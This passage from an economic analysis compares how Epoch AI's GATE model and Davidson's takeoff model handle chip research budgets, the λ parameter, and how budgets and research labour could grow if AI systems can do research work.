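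Replacing the planner's trillions with today's actual budget has a somewhat larger effect. *H* would grow by 27.5 percent a year instead of 43 to 47 percent, and after ten years the shortfall would be 0.7 to 0.85 orders of magnitude, or up to a tenth of the distance. That could delay full automation by months or perhaps a year or two, depending on how quickly spending and software advance, but automation in GATE would still be rapid. The planner's chip purchases matter more because they are several times larger and add computing power directly.

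GATE's planner can spend an implausible amount on chip research without much effect on the forecast date only because Epoch AI assumed a low value of λ, which means that most of the money has little effect. With λ at 0.4, a tenfold budget would add about 42 percentage points to yearly growth, and it would matter a great deal whether the budget was realistic.

In the takeoff model, research improves chips more strongly, but the preset rule raises the budget too slowly for this to matter at first. Davidson estimates that the transition in his best-guess scenario would take about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 with AI's contribution, which includes its work on software and in the wider economy as well as on chips. Even so, the comparison suggests that errors in modeling how AI joins the research effort matter more than errors in modeling how quickly companies hire people.

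### If AI does the research

The shortage of engineers is the main reason trillion-dollar research budgets seem implausible today. AI systems that could do the engineers' work would remove much of that shortage. A company could then expand its research by buying or renting chips, without bidding up salaries, and Epoch AI's reason for lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.14 would no longer apply. With λ back at 0.4, 5 percent interest and a flat compute bill of 1.3 trillion dollars, the balance rule would support about 1.5 trillion dollars of research, more than the takeoff model's cap. At the 22 percent interest rate that goes with a booming economy, it would still support about 540 billion dollars.

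The money would also buy plenty of research labor. If a researcher costs 250,000 dollars a year, including equipment, today's budget supports about half a million people. By GATE's default figures, a trillion dollars' worth of current chips could run a million digital workers on the hardest tasks. If hardware and software each became ten times more efficient, the same money would pay for 100 million.

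Most of a research budget like this would really be compute spending. A chip used to design other chips for part of the day and to answer customers' questions for the rest belongs to both of GATE's budgets. The takeoff model doesn't charge AI researchers to the research budget, so the cap of 1 percent of GWP limits only spending on people and equipment. The total value of the resources used in chip research could be well above that cap.

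Physical experiments would still limit how much money companies could spend productively. An AI system can test a circuit design in simulation, but a new manufacturing process needs trial wafers, specialized machines and weeks of production time, so chip design research would probably use AI labor sooner than manufacturing research. The large budgets would also have to come later than in GATE, whose planner starts spending trillions when AI can do only a tenth of all tasks. Davidson assumes that AI can automate research tasks somewhat more easily than the rest of the economy. If that is right, research spending could rise steeply before most other industries had changed much.
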